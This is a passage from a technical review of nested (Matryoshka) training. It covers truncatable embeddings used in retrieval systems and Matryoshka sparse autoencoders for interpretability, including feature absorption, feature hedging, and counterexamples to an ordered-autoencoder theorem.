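Small gains from truncation also deserve caution. BGE-M3 scored 0.489 with 768 coordinates and 0.478 with all 1,024, and *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* suggests that the last 256 add more noise than signal. But the full embedding scored 0.474 in another experiment in the same study, so a difference of about 0.01 is weak evidence that truncation helps.

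### The LinkedIn feed and patent search

LinkedIn's feed includes suggested posts from outside a member's network. In *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models*, Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2025) describe a system that embeds members and posts with a fine-tuned Llama 3 model and searches hundreds of millions of posts in under 50 milliseconds. The post index is stored on GPUs, and they trained the embedding with nested losses to reduce the space it takes up.

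Recall@10 is the share of a slower ranking model's top posts that the retrieval model also placed in its own top ten. It was 0.4242 with all 3,072 coordinates, 0.4225 with 512 and 0.3716 with 50. The same model without nested losses reached 0.4238, so nesting did not visibly reduce recall at full length.

Ramanujam and colleagues also compared truncation with adding a small network that projects the embedding to a shorter length. At 2,048 coordinates, the projections lost about 3% of recall and truncation lost none. At 512, where the storage saving is largest, the projections lost 1.0% to 1.1% and truncation lost 0.8% (the recall figures above imply 0.4%). Truncation still has the advantage that one training run covers every length.

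All of these numbers come from offline tests. LinkedIn also ran an A/B test with live users, in which revenue rose by 0.8%, but the model it used is listed with 3,072 dimensions, and reducing the embedding size was still future work. The live result therefore supports retrieval with a language model but does not test short prefixes.

*X-Embedding* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the patent data company Patsnap, fine-tunes Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to find earlier patents that could, on their own, defeat a new patent's claim to be novel or inventive. It trains with losses at two lengths, 64 and 1,024, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. Vectors for 300,000 patents take about 77 MB at length 64, compared with 1.2 GB at full length.

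The search found at least one such patent in its first ten results for 66.6% of queries and in its first 100 for 89.1%, averaged over languages and query types. It would suit the first stage of a retrieval system, since a slower method could re-rank the 100 results. But Wu and colleagues used 64 coordinates in every experiment, so we don't know how much better the full vector would have done.

Other patent models give some idea of the possible loss. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings*, truncated five models and found that all kept 94% to 98% of their nDCG@10 with 512 coordinates. With 64, Octen-8B kept 80.4% and Nemotron-1B only 62.5%. Models with longer embeddings generally coped better, which Yousefiramandi and Cooney attribute to information being spread more evenly across the coordinates. If they are right, the prefixes work because the code is redundant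 rather than ordered.

### How truncation fails

Truncating an embedding can cause a large loss on one task while barely changing the average. Cutting EmbeddingGemma 2's embeddings from 768 coordinates to 512 lowers its average score on 12 code search tasks only from 78.7 to 77.2. About two thirds of that drop comes from a single task, matching questions to SQL database queries, where the score falls from 72.5 to 61.1. Scores on most of the other 11 tasks barely change.

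There is also no reliable rule for which tasks truncation harms most, even among models evaluated on the same benchmark. With WeChat's model, classification was the least sensitive to truncation and retrieval the most. With EmbeddingGemma 2 truncated to 128 coordinates, however, image classification kept 73% of its score and image retrieval kept 83%.

Full-length scores also don't predict which model scores higher after truncation. *Chaos in the Text* (2026) compares its own model, Trident, with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On the original test collection, Trident leads by 0.2 points at 2,048 coordinates and by 7.4 at 128. When the collection mixes text and images, the Qwen3 model scores between 33 and 40 at every length. Trident scores higher there with 128 coordinates than Qwen3 does with 2,048, so adding coordinates doesn't make up for a model's poor handling of mixed collections.

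A larger database makes short prefixes riskier, because more unrelated documents can be near the query by chance. In a rough model where unrelated documents point in uniformly random directions, the closest of 10 million would typically have a cosine similarity to the query of about 0.09 with 3,072 coordinates, 0.32 with 256 and 0.59 with 64. A relevant document with a similarity of 0.5 would rank first at 256 coordinates, but at 64 about a hundred unrelated documents would rank above it.

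Real embeddings are not uniformly random, though Schechter Vera and colleagues include a training term that pushes unrelated pairs towards this pattern. The calculation is a reason to test a prefix on a database of realistic size. For a two-stage system, a direct check is to count how many of the top ten results from a full-length search appear in the shortlist. A similarity threshold chosen for full vectors also needs to be reset after truncation.

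Nested training can lower the full-length score, though it didn't at LinkedIn. *M3DR* (2025), a study of multilingual document search, reports a loss of about 3 points on two of its three benchmarks when training on six languages. The trade-off is sharper for binary codes. In *Matryoshka Hash Representations for Model-Aware Compact Semantic Retrieval* (2026), training a 32-byte code only at full width gave weak prefixes. Simply adding prefix losses improved the shortest prefix but made the full code worse. The paper's own training method avoided this trade-off, scoring an nDCG@10 of 0.556 with all 32 bytes and 0.502 with the first 16.

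### Useful prefixes and meaningful coordinates

Tests of truncated embeddings compare whole prefixes, so they can't detect a rotation of the coordinates between one supported length and the next. EmbeddingGemma 2 supports lengths of 128, 256, 512 and 768, which divide its coordinates into blocks of 128, 128, 256 and 256. If an engineer applies a random rotation to each block, using the same four rotations for every query and document, the cosine similarities at all four lengths stay the same, and so do the search results.

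The engineer could choose 81,536 rotation angles freely without changing any of the scores. But each coordinate in the first block would then be a mixture of 128 old ones. If coordinate 7 had responded to legal documents, for example, that response would be spread over the whole block.

The 2014 search tree does depend on the individual coordinates, because it branches on one bit at a time and a rotation before thresholding would change the bits. But each bit only has to divide the database usefully, and the division need not match anything a person could name. Good retrieval is therefore evidence that a prefix preserves useful similarities, but not that any single coordinate has a meaning.

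## Applying nested training to a sparse dictionary

Interpretability researchers, who need to read individual latents, took up nested training because large sparse dictionaries tend to lose their most general features. Bart Bussmann and Noa Nabeshima independently developed versions in December 2024, and both called their method Matryoshka SAE. They then combined their work and, with colleagues, tested the method on a larger language model in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

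### Why large dictionaries lose general features

A small dictionary has to use its latents for broad features. In a 300-latent dictionary for a small language model of children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent that was active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the closest match was inactive on "Lily" because a new latent represented that name instead. Researchers call this feature absorption. In feature splitting, a related problem, specific latents replace the general one entirely.

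Both problems come from the pressure to use few active latents. Suppose that 10 of 100 activations come from commas, 40 from other punctuation marks and 50 from words. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors that stand for "punctuation" and "comma". A comma has the activation p + c, any other mark has p, and a word has zero. Two different dictionaries, each with two latents, reconstruct all 100 activations perfectly.

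| Dictionary | Latent 1 active on | Latent 2 active on | Total active latents | Squared error with latent 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features (atoms along p and c) | All 50 marks | 10 commas | 60 | 10 |
| Absorbed (atoms along p and p + c) | 40 other marks | 10 commas | 50 | 20 |

The absorbed dictionary has fewer active latents, so a sparsity constraint favours it. But if we remove latent 2, the absorbed dictionary loses all of p + c on every comma, giving a squared error of 2. The dictionary with separate features loses only c, giving a squared error of 1. A loss on the one-latent prefix therefore favours separate features.

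Bussmann and colleagues say they use nesting to keep early latents from losing cases such as commas to later ones. Some of the losses exclude the later latents, so the early ones still have to represent those cases. They weren't trying to sort the atoms by variance or make the dictionary truncatable, and their main evaluations use every latent.

The protection is incomplete, even in this example. With no offset, the best single atom isn't p itself but an atom tilted about 13 degrees from p towards c, which lowers the one-latent error from 10 to 7.6. We should therefore expect nested training to mix a little of each specific feature into the general one. Bussmann and colleagues saw something similar in synthetic data with 20 features in a tree, where each specific feature occurred only together with its parent. An ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the nested one recovered the features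 with small leftover overlaps. (The data had 20 dimensions, so this test did not involve superposition.)

When a specific feature is strong, the nested loss can favour absorption instead of discouraging it. If commas had the activation p + 4c, using p as the first atom would leave an error of 160. An absorbed dictionary with the comma latent first would leave only 40, and separate features with c first would leave 50. It's hard to know how often this happens in a language model, since nobody has a list of the true features and their strengths.

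### From embedding coordinates to dictionary latents

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Only the loss changes. Write the reconstruction from the first m latents as

x̂(m) = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

where dⱼ is atom j and b is the learned offset. For a set M of dictionary sizes, the training loss is

L = Σ avg ‖x − x̂(m)‖², summed over the sizes m in M, plus α · (auxiliary loss)

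The auxiliary loss, weighted by α, comes from Gao and colleagues, who used it against dead latents. The table matches the parts of Matryoshka representation learning (MRL) to those of the sparse version, using the ResNet50 embedding and the main experiment of Bussmann and colleagues as examples.

| | MRL | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 2,048 embedding coordinates | 65,536 dictionary latents |
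| Prefix loss | Classification loss | Squared reconstruction error |
| Output from a prefix | Usually a separate classifier for each length | One decoder and one offset for all lengths |
| Prefix lengths | 8, 16, 32, …, 2,048 | 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 |
| Usual way to use it | Keep a prefix | Keep all latents |

Despite its name, the method is mathematically closer than MRL to nested dropout, which also uses squared error and a shared decoder. Its sum of losses over a few chosen prefix lengths comes from MRL.

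Suppose a dictionary has four latents with orthonormal atoms and zero offset, the code is (3, 0, 2, 1), and the prefix lengths are 2 and 4. The first two latents reconstruct 3d₁ and miss 2d₃ + d₄, so their squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. All four latents together reconstruct the input exactly, so the nested loss, which sums the two errors, is 5 + 0 = 5.

If we swap latents 1 and 3 together with their atoms, the code becomes (2, 0, 3, 1). The full reconstruction is still exact, but the short prefix now has a squared error of 3² + 1² = 10, so the nested loss rises from 5 to 10. If we instead swap latents 1 and 2, the code becomes (0, 3, 2, 1) and the loss stays at 5, because both latents belong to the same block.

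For orthonormal atoms, each latent adds its squared activation to the loss once for every prefix that leaves it out. Averaged over the data, the loss is therefore lowest when the atoms with the largest mean squared activation are in the first block. Mean squared activation depends on how often a latent is active and how strongly. A feature present in half of all inputs with strength 1 has a mean square of 0.5, while one present in 5% of inputs with strength 4 has 0.8 and would come first. General features therefore come early only if specific ones aren't much stronger, which is the same condition as in the comma example.

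### What changes in a sparse code

The main experiment uses Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. The shortest prefix has nearly that many latents, and the other four have more. A linear prefix of 2,304 latents could copy the input exactly. Sparsity prevents this, so a sparse prefix's error depends on both how many latents it contains and how many of them are active.

The latents are also non-negative, so each one can only add its atom. Correcting an overshoot on some inputs and an undershoot on others therefore takes two atoms. In a principal component code, latent 7 alone can correct the first six in either direction along its axis.

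The third change is that the encoder picks the active latents from the full dictionary before the loss cuts the code into prefixes. Bussmann and colleagues use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs. With a batch of 2,048 and an average of 40 active latents per input, it keeps the 81,920 largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so some inputs get more than 40 active latents and others fewer. The input is not encoded again for each prefix, so a short prefix can only use whichever of its latents BatchTopK kept.

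This matters when atoms overlap. For example, the unit atoms d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) reconstruct the input (1.6, 0.8) exactly with the code (1, 1). Cutting off latent 2 leaves d₁, with a squared error of 1. An autoencoder with d₁ as its only atom would use the code 1.6 and have a squared error of 0.64. Orthonormal atoms don't have this problem, because the best value of each latent doesn't depend on which others are present.

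Bussmann and colleagues also measured how the active latents were distributed across the blocks of an SAE with 36,864 latents, of which an average of 32 were active. The first 2,304 latents, a sixteenth of the dictionary, accounted for 22 of the 32, and the last block, half of the dictionary, accounted for about 3. Each prefix explained less of the variance than a separate BatchTopK autoencoder with the same size and average number of active latents. In MRL, by contrast, the prefixes mostly matched or beat networks trained for a single length.

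After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the competition among latents within the batch. Whether a latent is active no longer depends on the other latents, so a user who wants a smaller dictionary can compute just the first block.

### Fixed and random prefixes

Bussmann and colleagues describe two ways to choose M. The prefixes can stay fixed throughout training or be drawn at random for each batch. In their synthetic test, each batch used ten prefixes. One was always the full dictionary, and the lengths of the others were drawn from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours short prefixes. Including the full dictionary every time prevents the late latents from receiving too little training signal, as they did under the geometric schedule of nested dropout.

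Fixed prefixes leave the order within each block undetermined, just as block training does in a linear code. Random prefixes might give a finer order, because a prefix can end between any two neighbouring latents. Bussmann and colleagues compared the two on dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, with 3, 5 and 10 prefixes, and found similar results. Random prefixes did slightly worse on some tasks that test whether single latents capture single concepts. They may also complicate training across several GPUs, so the main experiment used fixed prefixes. The comparisons did not measure whether the latents were in a consistent order.

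With five equally weighted losses, the weights w(j) fall from 1 in the first block to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the later ones. Bussmann and colleagues also tried weighting each loss by the number of latents it adds. For the five sizes in the main experiment, this would change the weights to 1, 0.97, 0.91, 0.78 and 0.53, bringing the objective closer to that of ordinary training. The autoencoder's effect on the language model's predictions shrank to about that of an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder, but absorption got worse.

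Changing the number of prefixes produced a similar trade-off. Three prefixes gave better predictions but more absorption than five. Ten gave slightly less absorption than five, but much worse predictions and latents that were harder to interpret. The prefix losses seem to compete, since the choice of losses affects what the dictionary learns, whereas in a linear autoencoder any positive weights would lead to the same optimum. However, these runs used only 200 million tokens, so some of the difference may come from unfinished training.

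In another variant, the earlier latents were not trained on the losses of longer prefixes, so each block learned to correct the error left by the previous blocks, much as in sequential nesting. Absorption improved when few latents were active, but predictions and several concept tests got worse. Early latents in the standard version apparently benefit from training alongside the later ones, which suggests that the best small dictionary is not always part of the best large one.

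### Effect on absorption

For the main test, Bussmann and colleagues trained nested dictionaries on 500 million tokens and compared them with six other designs. They measured absorption with a spelling task, first using a probe (a simple classifier) to find the direction in the activations that encodes a word's first letter. They then counted how often the latents for that letter stayed inactive on a word that starts with it because a latent for the specific word activated instead.

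With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested dictionary and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The nested dictionary needed one latent per letter on average, and BatchTopK needed three. The difference is large enough to be convincing for this task, but first letters are unusually well-defined general features, and the result may not carry over to vaguer ones.

Nesting reduced the explained variance from 72% to 70%. Bussmann and colleagues expected such a loss because absorption is an efficient way to use a limited number of active latents. When they fed the reconstructions back into the language model, its predictions were about as good as with the other designs, at least when more latents were active. Training took around 50% longer.

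Results on a small chess-playing model were less favourable. The state of the board provides known features, and the nested dictionary recovered them about as well as other designs when few latents were active, and slightly worse when many were. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the model's 512-dimensional activations are too small for the larger numbers of active latents, but the result still matters because few tests have known features.

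### Nesting by activity rank

A sparse code can also be nested over the number of active latents. For each input, we sort the latents by activation and compute the loss using only the strongest, then the strongest two, and so on. *Rank Ordered Autoencoders* (Bertens, 2016) proposed this long before Matryoshka SAEs and described it as a deterministic version of nested dropout on the sorted output. Its objective weights the error after the r strongest latents by r, so errors that remain after more latents are penalized more.

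Bertens hoped to get sparse codes without choosing a sparsity level. He trained 169 latents on 7 × 7 patches of small colour photographs and obtained edge and colour detectors, with only a few latents active per patch. He did not compare the method with other sparse autoencoders. He likened the method to principal component analysis, because each latent fits what the stronger ones leave over. The resemblance is loose, since the strongest latent for one patch may be inactive for the next.

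In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) use a similar loss for a more practical purpose. An ordinary TopK autoencoder works best at the number of active latents it was trained with, so getting several sparsity levels requires training several dictionaries. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, averages the reconstruction errors from using the top 1, top 2, and so on up to the top 128 latents.

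Balagansky and colleagues trained one such autoencoder with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B and compared it with separate TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained with 32, 64 and 128 active latents. The single model matched or beat all of them at reconstruction. Its latents were also about as interpretable with 128 active as with 32, according to an automated score, whereas the separate models tended to become less interpretable as more latents were active. They could leave out most of the losses when training the single model. Keeping only the losses for 1 active latent and every eighth number after that gave the same reconstruction quality, but keeping only those for 1, 64 and 128 made reconstruction clearly worse with fewer than 128 active.

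The extra losses take almost no time, because the reconstructions are running sums over at most 128 atoms. With an optimised implementation, a training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for TopK.

Rank nesting doesn't give the dictionary an order. For the code (3, 0, 2, 1) with orthonormal atoms, keeping the one, two or three strongest latents leaves squared errors of 5, 1 and 0. Rearranging the four latents doesn't change these errors, because rank nesting sorts the latents by strength.

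Rank nesting also favours the absorbed dictionary in the comma example, whereas nesting by position favours separate features. Keeping only the strongest latent for each input leaves an error of 10 with separate features and zero with the absorbed dictionary, which has one latent for every kind of mark.

Balagansky and colleagues found that HierarchicalTopK latents are active less often and more strongly than ordinary ones, though they did not measure absorption. They suggest that the loss encourages latents that can reconstruct an input alone, as we would expect from the example. Good reconstruction at every sparsity level is therefore not evidence that a dictionary has kept its general features.

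### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind used nested training in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 3 language models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes autoencoders for every layer of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their dictionaries have about 16,000 to a million latents. The collection also includes transcoders, which use a sparse code to predict the output of part of a layer. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team trained with "a version of Matryoshka loss" because of evidence that it reduces absorption.

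These autoencoders use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. The number of active latents isn't fixed, so whether an early latent is active doesn't depend on later ones. McDougall and colleagues don't list the prefix lengths, which makes it hard for a user to know where each block ends.

They made some use of the order themselves when initialising models that span several layers. They took prefixes of the single-layer dictionaries, assuming that the early latents were the most important. This produced many duplicates, because dictionaries for different layers had learned nearly the same concepts. They fixed this by going through the layers in order and skipping latents that closely resembled ones they had already chosen.

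McDougall and colleagues also found that, in autoencoders for the 1-billion-parameter model, early latents were active much more often than late ones, but the dictionary was not strictly sorted by frequency. The loss gives no reason to expect strict sorting, since a rarely active latent can still remove a lot of error when it is active. They still list whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem.

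## Whether the principal-component guarantee holds for sparse dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs train on only a few prefixes, so the latents within each block remain interchangeable. Wang and colleagues returned to nested dropout to remove this freedom. Their ordered sparse autoencoder gives every prefix length of the dictionary some weight. They claim that, under a spark condition, the optimum is the true dictionary, with its atoms ordered by how often they are active. This would be the sparse counterpart of what Rippel and colleagues proved for principal components. The theorem is false as stated, but weaker versions hold.

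### The theorem

The theorem assumes noise-free data. Each input is an exact combination of at most m atoms from a true dictionary, with non-negative coefficients. The atoms have unit length, and the spark of the dictionary exceeds 2m. The encoder can be any function. TopK first selects the m active latents from the whole dictionary, and the loss then cuts the code at each prefix length. (The definition of the loss stops at length m, but the proof continues to the full length K, which must be the intended range.)

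The proof has three steps:

1. Lemma 3.1 states that any minimiser of the nested loss also minimises the full loss. The true dictionary has a full loss of zero, so the minimiser must reconstruct the data perfectly.
2. By the uniqueness result for sparse dictionaries, the minimiser then has the true atoms, up to order and scale. Unit length and non-negative codes fix the scale.
3. The true atoms are numbered by frequency, so the order must be the true one.

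The second step needs varied data as well as a large spark, but varied data isn't among the theorem's assumptions. In the earlier example with punctuation marks and commas, p and p + c are the only nonzero inputs. With two latents allowed to be active, the dictionaries (p, c) and (p, p + c) both reconstruct these inputs perfectly, although the spark condition holds. Adding the missing assumption easily fixes this. The first and third steps have more serious problems.

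A 21 January 2026 copy of the preprint record for Wang and colleagues lists only the original version, dated 1 December 2025, and no correction.

### The gap in the lemma

For a linear autoencoder, the lemma follows from the Eckart-Young theorem because one solution minimises every prefix loss. Sparse dictionaries have no such theorem, so Wang and colleagues try a perturbation argument.

They suppose that a minimiser of the nested loss leaves some error in the full reconstruction. The last atom appears only in that reconstruction, so turning it a little leaves the loss on every shorter prefix unchanged. If some small turn reduces the full error, it also reduces the nested loss, contradicting the assumption that the dictionary was a minimiser. The argument is correct up to this point.

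To find a suitable turn, they compute

v = Σᵢ y(i) · r(i)

where r(i) is the remaining error on input i and y(i) is the activation of the last latent. Turning the last atom towards v reduces the error if v has a component perpendicular to the atom. Wang and colleagues say that v can't be zero because the errors and the activations are not all zero. But the sum can still vanish. For example, if the last latent is active only on inputs that the dictionary reconstructs perfectly, every term is zero.

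The perpendicular component also vanishes whenever the last atom fits the data as well as it can given the codes, which is true of every minimiser. The argument therefore excludes only dictionaries whose last atom could fit better, and those could not have been minimisers anyway.

The proof treats a last latent that is never active as a separate case. Wang and colleagues say that removing it and renumbering the others would strictly reduce the nested loss. But removing an unused latent doesn't change any reconstruction, so the loss stays the same.

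### A counterexample

The following counterexample was calculated for this reference. Suppose 60% of inputs equal atom 1 and 40% equal atom 2. Both atoms have unit length, and their cosine similarity is 0.95 (an angle of about 18 degrees). The dictionary has two latents, only one of which may be active for any input, and the two prefixes have weight ½ each. All of the theorem's conditions hold, and so does the missing condition, since each atom appears alone.

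If the dictionary contains the true atoms, cutting off the second latent leaves the atom-2 inputs with no active latent. Their squared error is 1, so the one-latent loss is 0.4. The dictionary could instead use a single atom for both kinds of input and never activate the second latent. The best such atom lies about 7 degrees from atom 1 and 11 degrees from atom 2, giving squared errors of 0.016 and 0.036.

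| Dictionary | One-latent loss | Full loss | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True atoms, more frequent one first | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| True atoms, less frequent one first | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| One blended atom, second latent unused | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Each kind of input can activate only one latent, and if both activate latent 2, the one-latent loss is 1. The blended dictionary is therefore the global minimum of the nested loss, but it doesn't minimise the full loss, which contradicts the lemma.

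Using the idle second latent for the atom-2 inputs would remove their error of 0.036 at full length. But latent 1 would then have to be inactive on those inputs, which would raise their error in the short prefix from 0.036 to 1.

Blending doesn't require atoms this similar. If the cosine similarity is c, the loss of the blended dictionary is

½ · (1 − √(1 − 0.96(1 − c²)))

This is less than 0.2 when c² exceeds 1/3, so blending is better when the cosine similarity is above about 0.58 (an angle below about 55 degrees).

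The example has as many dimensions as atoms, whereas sparse autoencoders usually have more atoms than dimensions. The guarantee can fail in that case too. Suppose three atoms lie in a plane at 0, 18 and −18 degrees, with frequencies of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the three prefixes have equal weights. The spark is 3, which is enough to make codes with one active latent unique. The nested loss is 0.233 when each input is coded with its own atom, but only 0.048 when every input is coded with the middle atom.

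The two features may also seem too common to be realistic, since one of them is always active. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any optimum of ordinary dictionary learning must meet when the penalty is on the sum of the latents. He shows that strongly aligned features are unstable if they are never inactive together. Mutually exclusive features are stable at any angle if all of them are inactive together on at least half of the inputs.

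We can meet that condition by making 90% of the inputs zero, so that atom 1 occurs in 6% of inputs and atom 2 in 4%. Every loss in the table shrinks by a factor of ten, and blending still has the lowest loss. Nested training can therefore merge features that, according to Dorrell's analysis, ordinary dictionary learning would keep separate. Adding a learned offset makes little difference here because most inputs are zero.

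### Ordering pressure and blending pressure

Which dictionary has the lower loss also depends on the weights. In the two-atom example, the true dictionary's loss is 0.4 times the weight on the short prefix, while the blended one's is 0.024 whatever the weights are. The true dictionary therefore has the lower loss if the short prefix has less than about 6% of the weight. The principal components, by contrast, are optimal for any positive weights.

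The same calculation applies to a pair of latents i < j in a longer code. Blending wins if more than 6% of the draws that keep latent i drop latent j:

(w(i) − w(j)) / w(i) > 0.06

This ignores any use that other features could make of the latent that blending frees, which would favour blending further.

Under a geometric schedule with ρ = 0.9, 10% of the draws that include a latent truncate the code immediately after it, so the two atoms would merge even if they were neighbours. With ρ = 0.97, the share is 3%, and the atoms stay separate if they are at most two positions apart. Under a uniform schedule with 100 latents, neighbouring atoms stay separate except near the end of the code, where fewer of the draws that include one latent also include the next.

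The difference w(i) − w(j) also determines the order of latents i and j. Block training sets it to zero within a block, so two similar atoms in the same block can swap places, but training does not favor merging them. Full-prefix training fixes their order and does favor merging them. Fixing the order did not worsen the optimum for a linear code, but a sparse dictionary can lose an atom as a result.

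### Order by energy

The third step of the proof assumes that the nested loss sorts atoms by frequency. Wang and colleagues number the true atoms by frequency and conclude that only the identity permutation preserves this numbering. But the numbering is a convention for describing the true dictionary, and nothing in the proof connects it to the loss.

Suppose two atoms are perpendicular and exactly one is active on each input. Atom A is active on 40% of inputs with magnitude 2, and atom B on 60% with magnitude 1. Cutting off the second atom leaves an average squared error of 0.4 · 2² = 1.6 if that atom is A, or 0.6 · 1² = 0.6 if it is B. With equal weights on the two prefixes, the nested loss is 0.8 with B first and 0.3 with A first.

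The optimum therefore puts A first, although B should come first according to the theorem. Blending A and B into a single atom for both kinds of input doesn't help, since the loss is then at least 0.6. So even where nested training recovers the right atoms, it sorts them by energy (mean squared activation), as principal component analysis sorts directions by variance.

Ordering atoms by frequency or by energy gives the same result if all atoms have the same distribution of magnitudes. Wang and colleagues generated their main synthetic data this way, so that experiment couldn't distinguish the two orderings. The atoms also pointed in random directions in 80 dimensions, where a typical pair has an absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.11, so the test lacked most of the overlap that favors blending.

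Ordering atoms by energy isn't an exact rule either. If latents are active together and their atoms overlap, the errors from dropping them can add up or partly cancel, so an atom's best position depends on which other atoms the prefix leaves out.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold in real data, and that a wrongly specified order could suppress equally valid alternatives. The counterexamples show that the problem arises even when all the stated assumptions hold.

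### The missing shared optimum

Rewriting the theorem in terms of energy could correct the ordering error but not blending, which occurs because sparse dictionaries generally lack nested minimisers. In the two-atom example, the best one-latent dictionary is the blended atom, with a loss of 0.024. The best two-latent dictionary consists of the true atoms, not the blended one, and has a loss of zero. A single dictionary that achieved both minima would have a nested loss of 0.012, but no such dictionary exists, so the floor argument that worked for principal components fails here, as it did for the depots.

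The blended atom is the first principal component of the data, if we measure variance from zero. A one-latent prefix with no offset always does best by finding this direction. So the guarantee for principal components still applies to the first latent, which is why it fails to match a true atom.

TopK makes the problem worse by selecting the active latents once for all prefixes. If each prefix could choose its own active latent for each input, the one-latent prefix could approximate the atom-2 inputs using atom 1, and the true atoms would give a nested loss of 0.0195. The optimum would be slightly lower, at 0.0149, with atom 2 recovered exactly and the first learned atom tilted about 4 degrees from atom 1 towards atom 2. The missing shared optimum would then cause only this small tilt, which shared selection turns into a complete merger.

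### Feature hedging

Blending also occurs without nested training. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that any sparse autoencoder with fewer latents than features tends to mix correlated features into the same latent. This mixing, which they call feature hedging, occurs because reconstructing two features imperfectly can give a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly.

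The simplest experiments used one latent and two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the latent learned the first feature correctly, and the offset included the second with a magnitude of 0.2, the probability that the second feature occurs. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent also included some of the second. When the first feature made the second less likely, the latent included a negative amount of the second.

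The features here are perpendicular, unlike the atoms in the counterexample, but they are active together. Overlapping directions and correlated activity both tilt the principal component away from the individual features.

To confirm the cause, Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss as the latent turned from a parent feature towards its child. When the parent occurred alone in 30% of inputs and with the child in 10%, the loss was lowest at a direction between the two features. Without an offset, this direction is about 17 degrees from the parent. When they swapped the two frequencies, it is about 40 degrees from the parent, so the latent is close to an equal mixture of parent and child.

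A stronger sparsity penalty didn't move either minimum, because adding some of the child to a latent doesn't make the latent active more often. But a high enough penalty sometimes removes hedging between positively correlated features that don't form a hierarchy, according to an April 2025 update to the forum version of *Feature Hedging*.

Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, while hedging gets worse in smaller ones, where one of the features has no latent. Chanin and colleagues argue that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging, because each short prefix of a Matryoshka SAE acts as a small dictionary.

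### Evidence from language models

In language models, Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained a sparse autoencoder, added 64 latents and continued training. An old atom that had absorbed part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old atoms moved within the span of the new ones, compared with an autoencoder trained equally long without added latents. They then subtracted the movement within the span of 64 random directions.

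On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in small dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero even with 65,536. When a single latent was added to one autoencoder, it came to represent CSS files in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in links to such files. This is the kind of change we would expect from hedging.

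The trend with size is weaker evidence than it appears. Adding 64 latents makes a dictionary of 128 latents 50% larger but a dictionary of 65,536 only 0.1% larger, so the smaller one would probably change more anyway. Random directions are also a lenient comparison. Trained atoms concentrate in directions where the activations vary a lot, so the old atoms might move in those directions even without hedging. The toy models are more convincing evidence for the mechanism, and the measurements suggest that something similar happens in practice.

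Results on synthetic benchmarks with known features fit this account. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that stronger correlations between features increased the variance that sparse autoencoders explained but slightly reduced their accuracy at detecting features. A latent that mixes correlated features would have both effects. Matryoshka SAEs still matched the true features better than the other designs did in every variation tested. Hedging may therefore be acceptable when absorption is the larger problem.

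*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports less favourable results for Matryoshka SAEs. On synthetic hierarchies, they reduced absorption only in some runs, and in those runs they introduced negative correlations between features at the same level and partly misaligned the atoms. An autoencoder based on matching pursuit, which chooses atoms one at a time and subtracts each from the input before choosing the next, recovered the dictionary perfectly when features within a level were uncorrelated.

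### Evidence against merging

Two studies from September 2026 report little or no merging. *HiPACE* (2026) examined 50 families of related words in Pythia-160m, a small language model. For each family, it compared the encoder and decoder directions of the latent that was most often the strongest. The median hedging score, which is 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity between the two directions, was only 0.014. *HiPACE* concluded that hedging did not explain its results.

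However, this score can't detect the kind of hedging that Chanin and colleagues describe, which changes the encoder and decoder in the same way. In the two-atom counterexample, the blended latent's encoder and decoder directions are the same, so its score would be exactly zero even though it has completely merged two features.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) found no merging in 200 training runs on synthetic data, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. "Nested" here describes pairs of features in the data, not the training method. If we treat the runs as repeated trials with the same probability of merging, that probability is at most about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

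But the autoencoders recovered almost none of the individual features either. Only 215 of 51,200 possible matches succeeded (0.42%), although the reconstruction error was close to zero. The codes also had roughly ten times as many active latents as the true codes. An autoencoder with that many active latents gains little by merging two features into one, so this result is weak evidence about short prefixes with strict sparsity.

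In theory, autoencoders without nested losses can also fail to recover the features. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* finds that the sparse reconstruction objective can itself favour merging and splitting features, even with unlimited data. Nested training adds another cause of merging.

### When a guarantee survives

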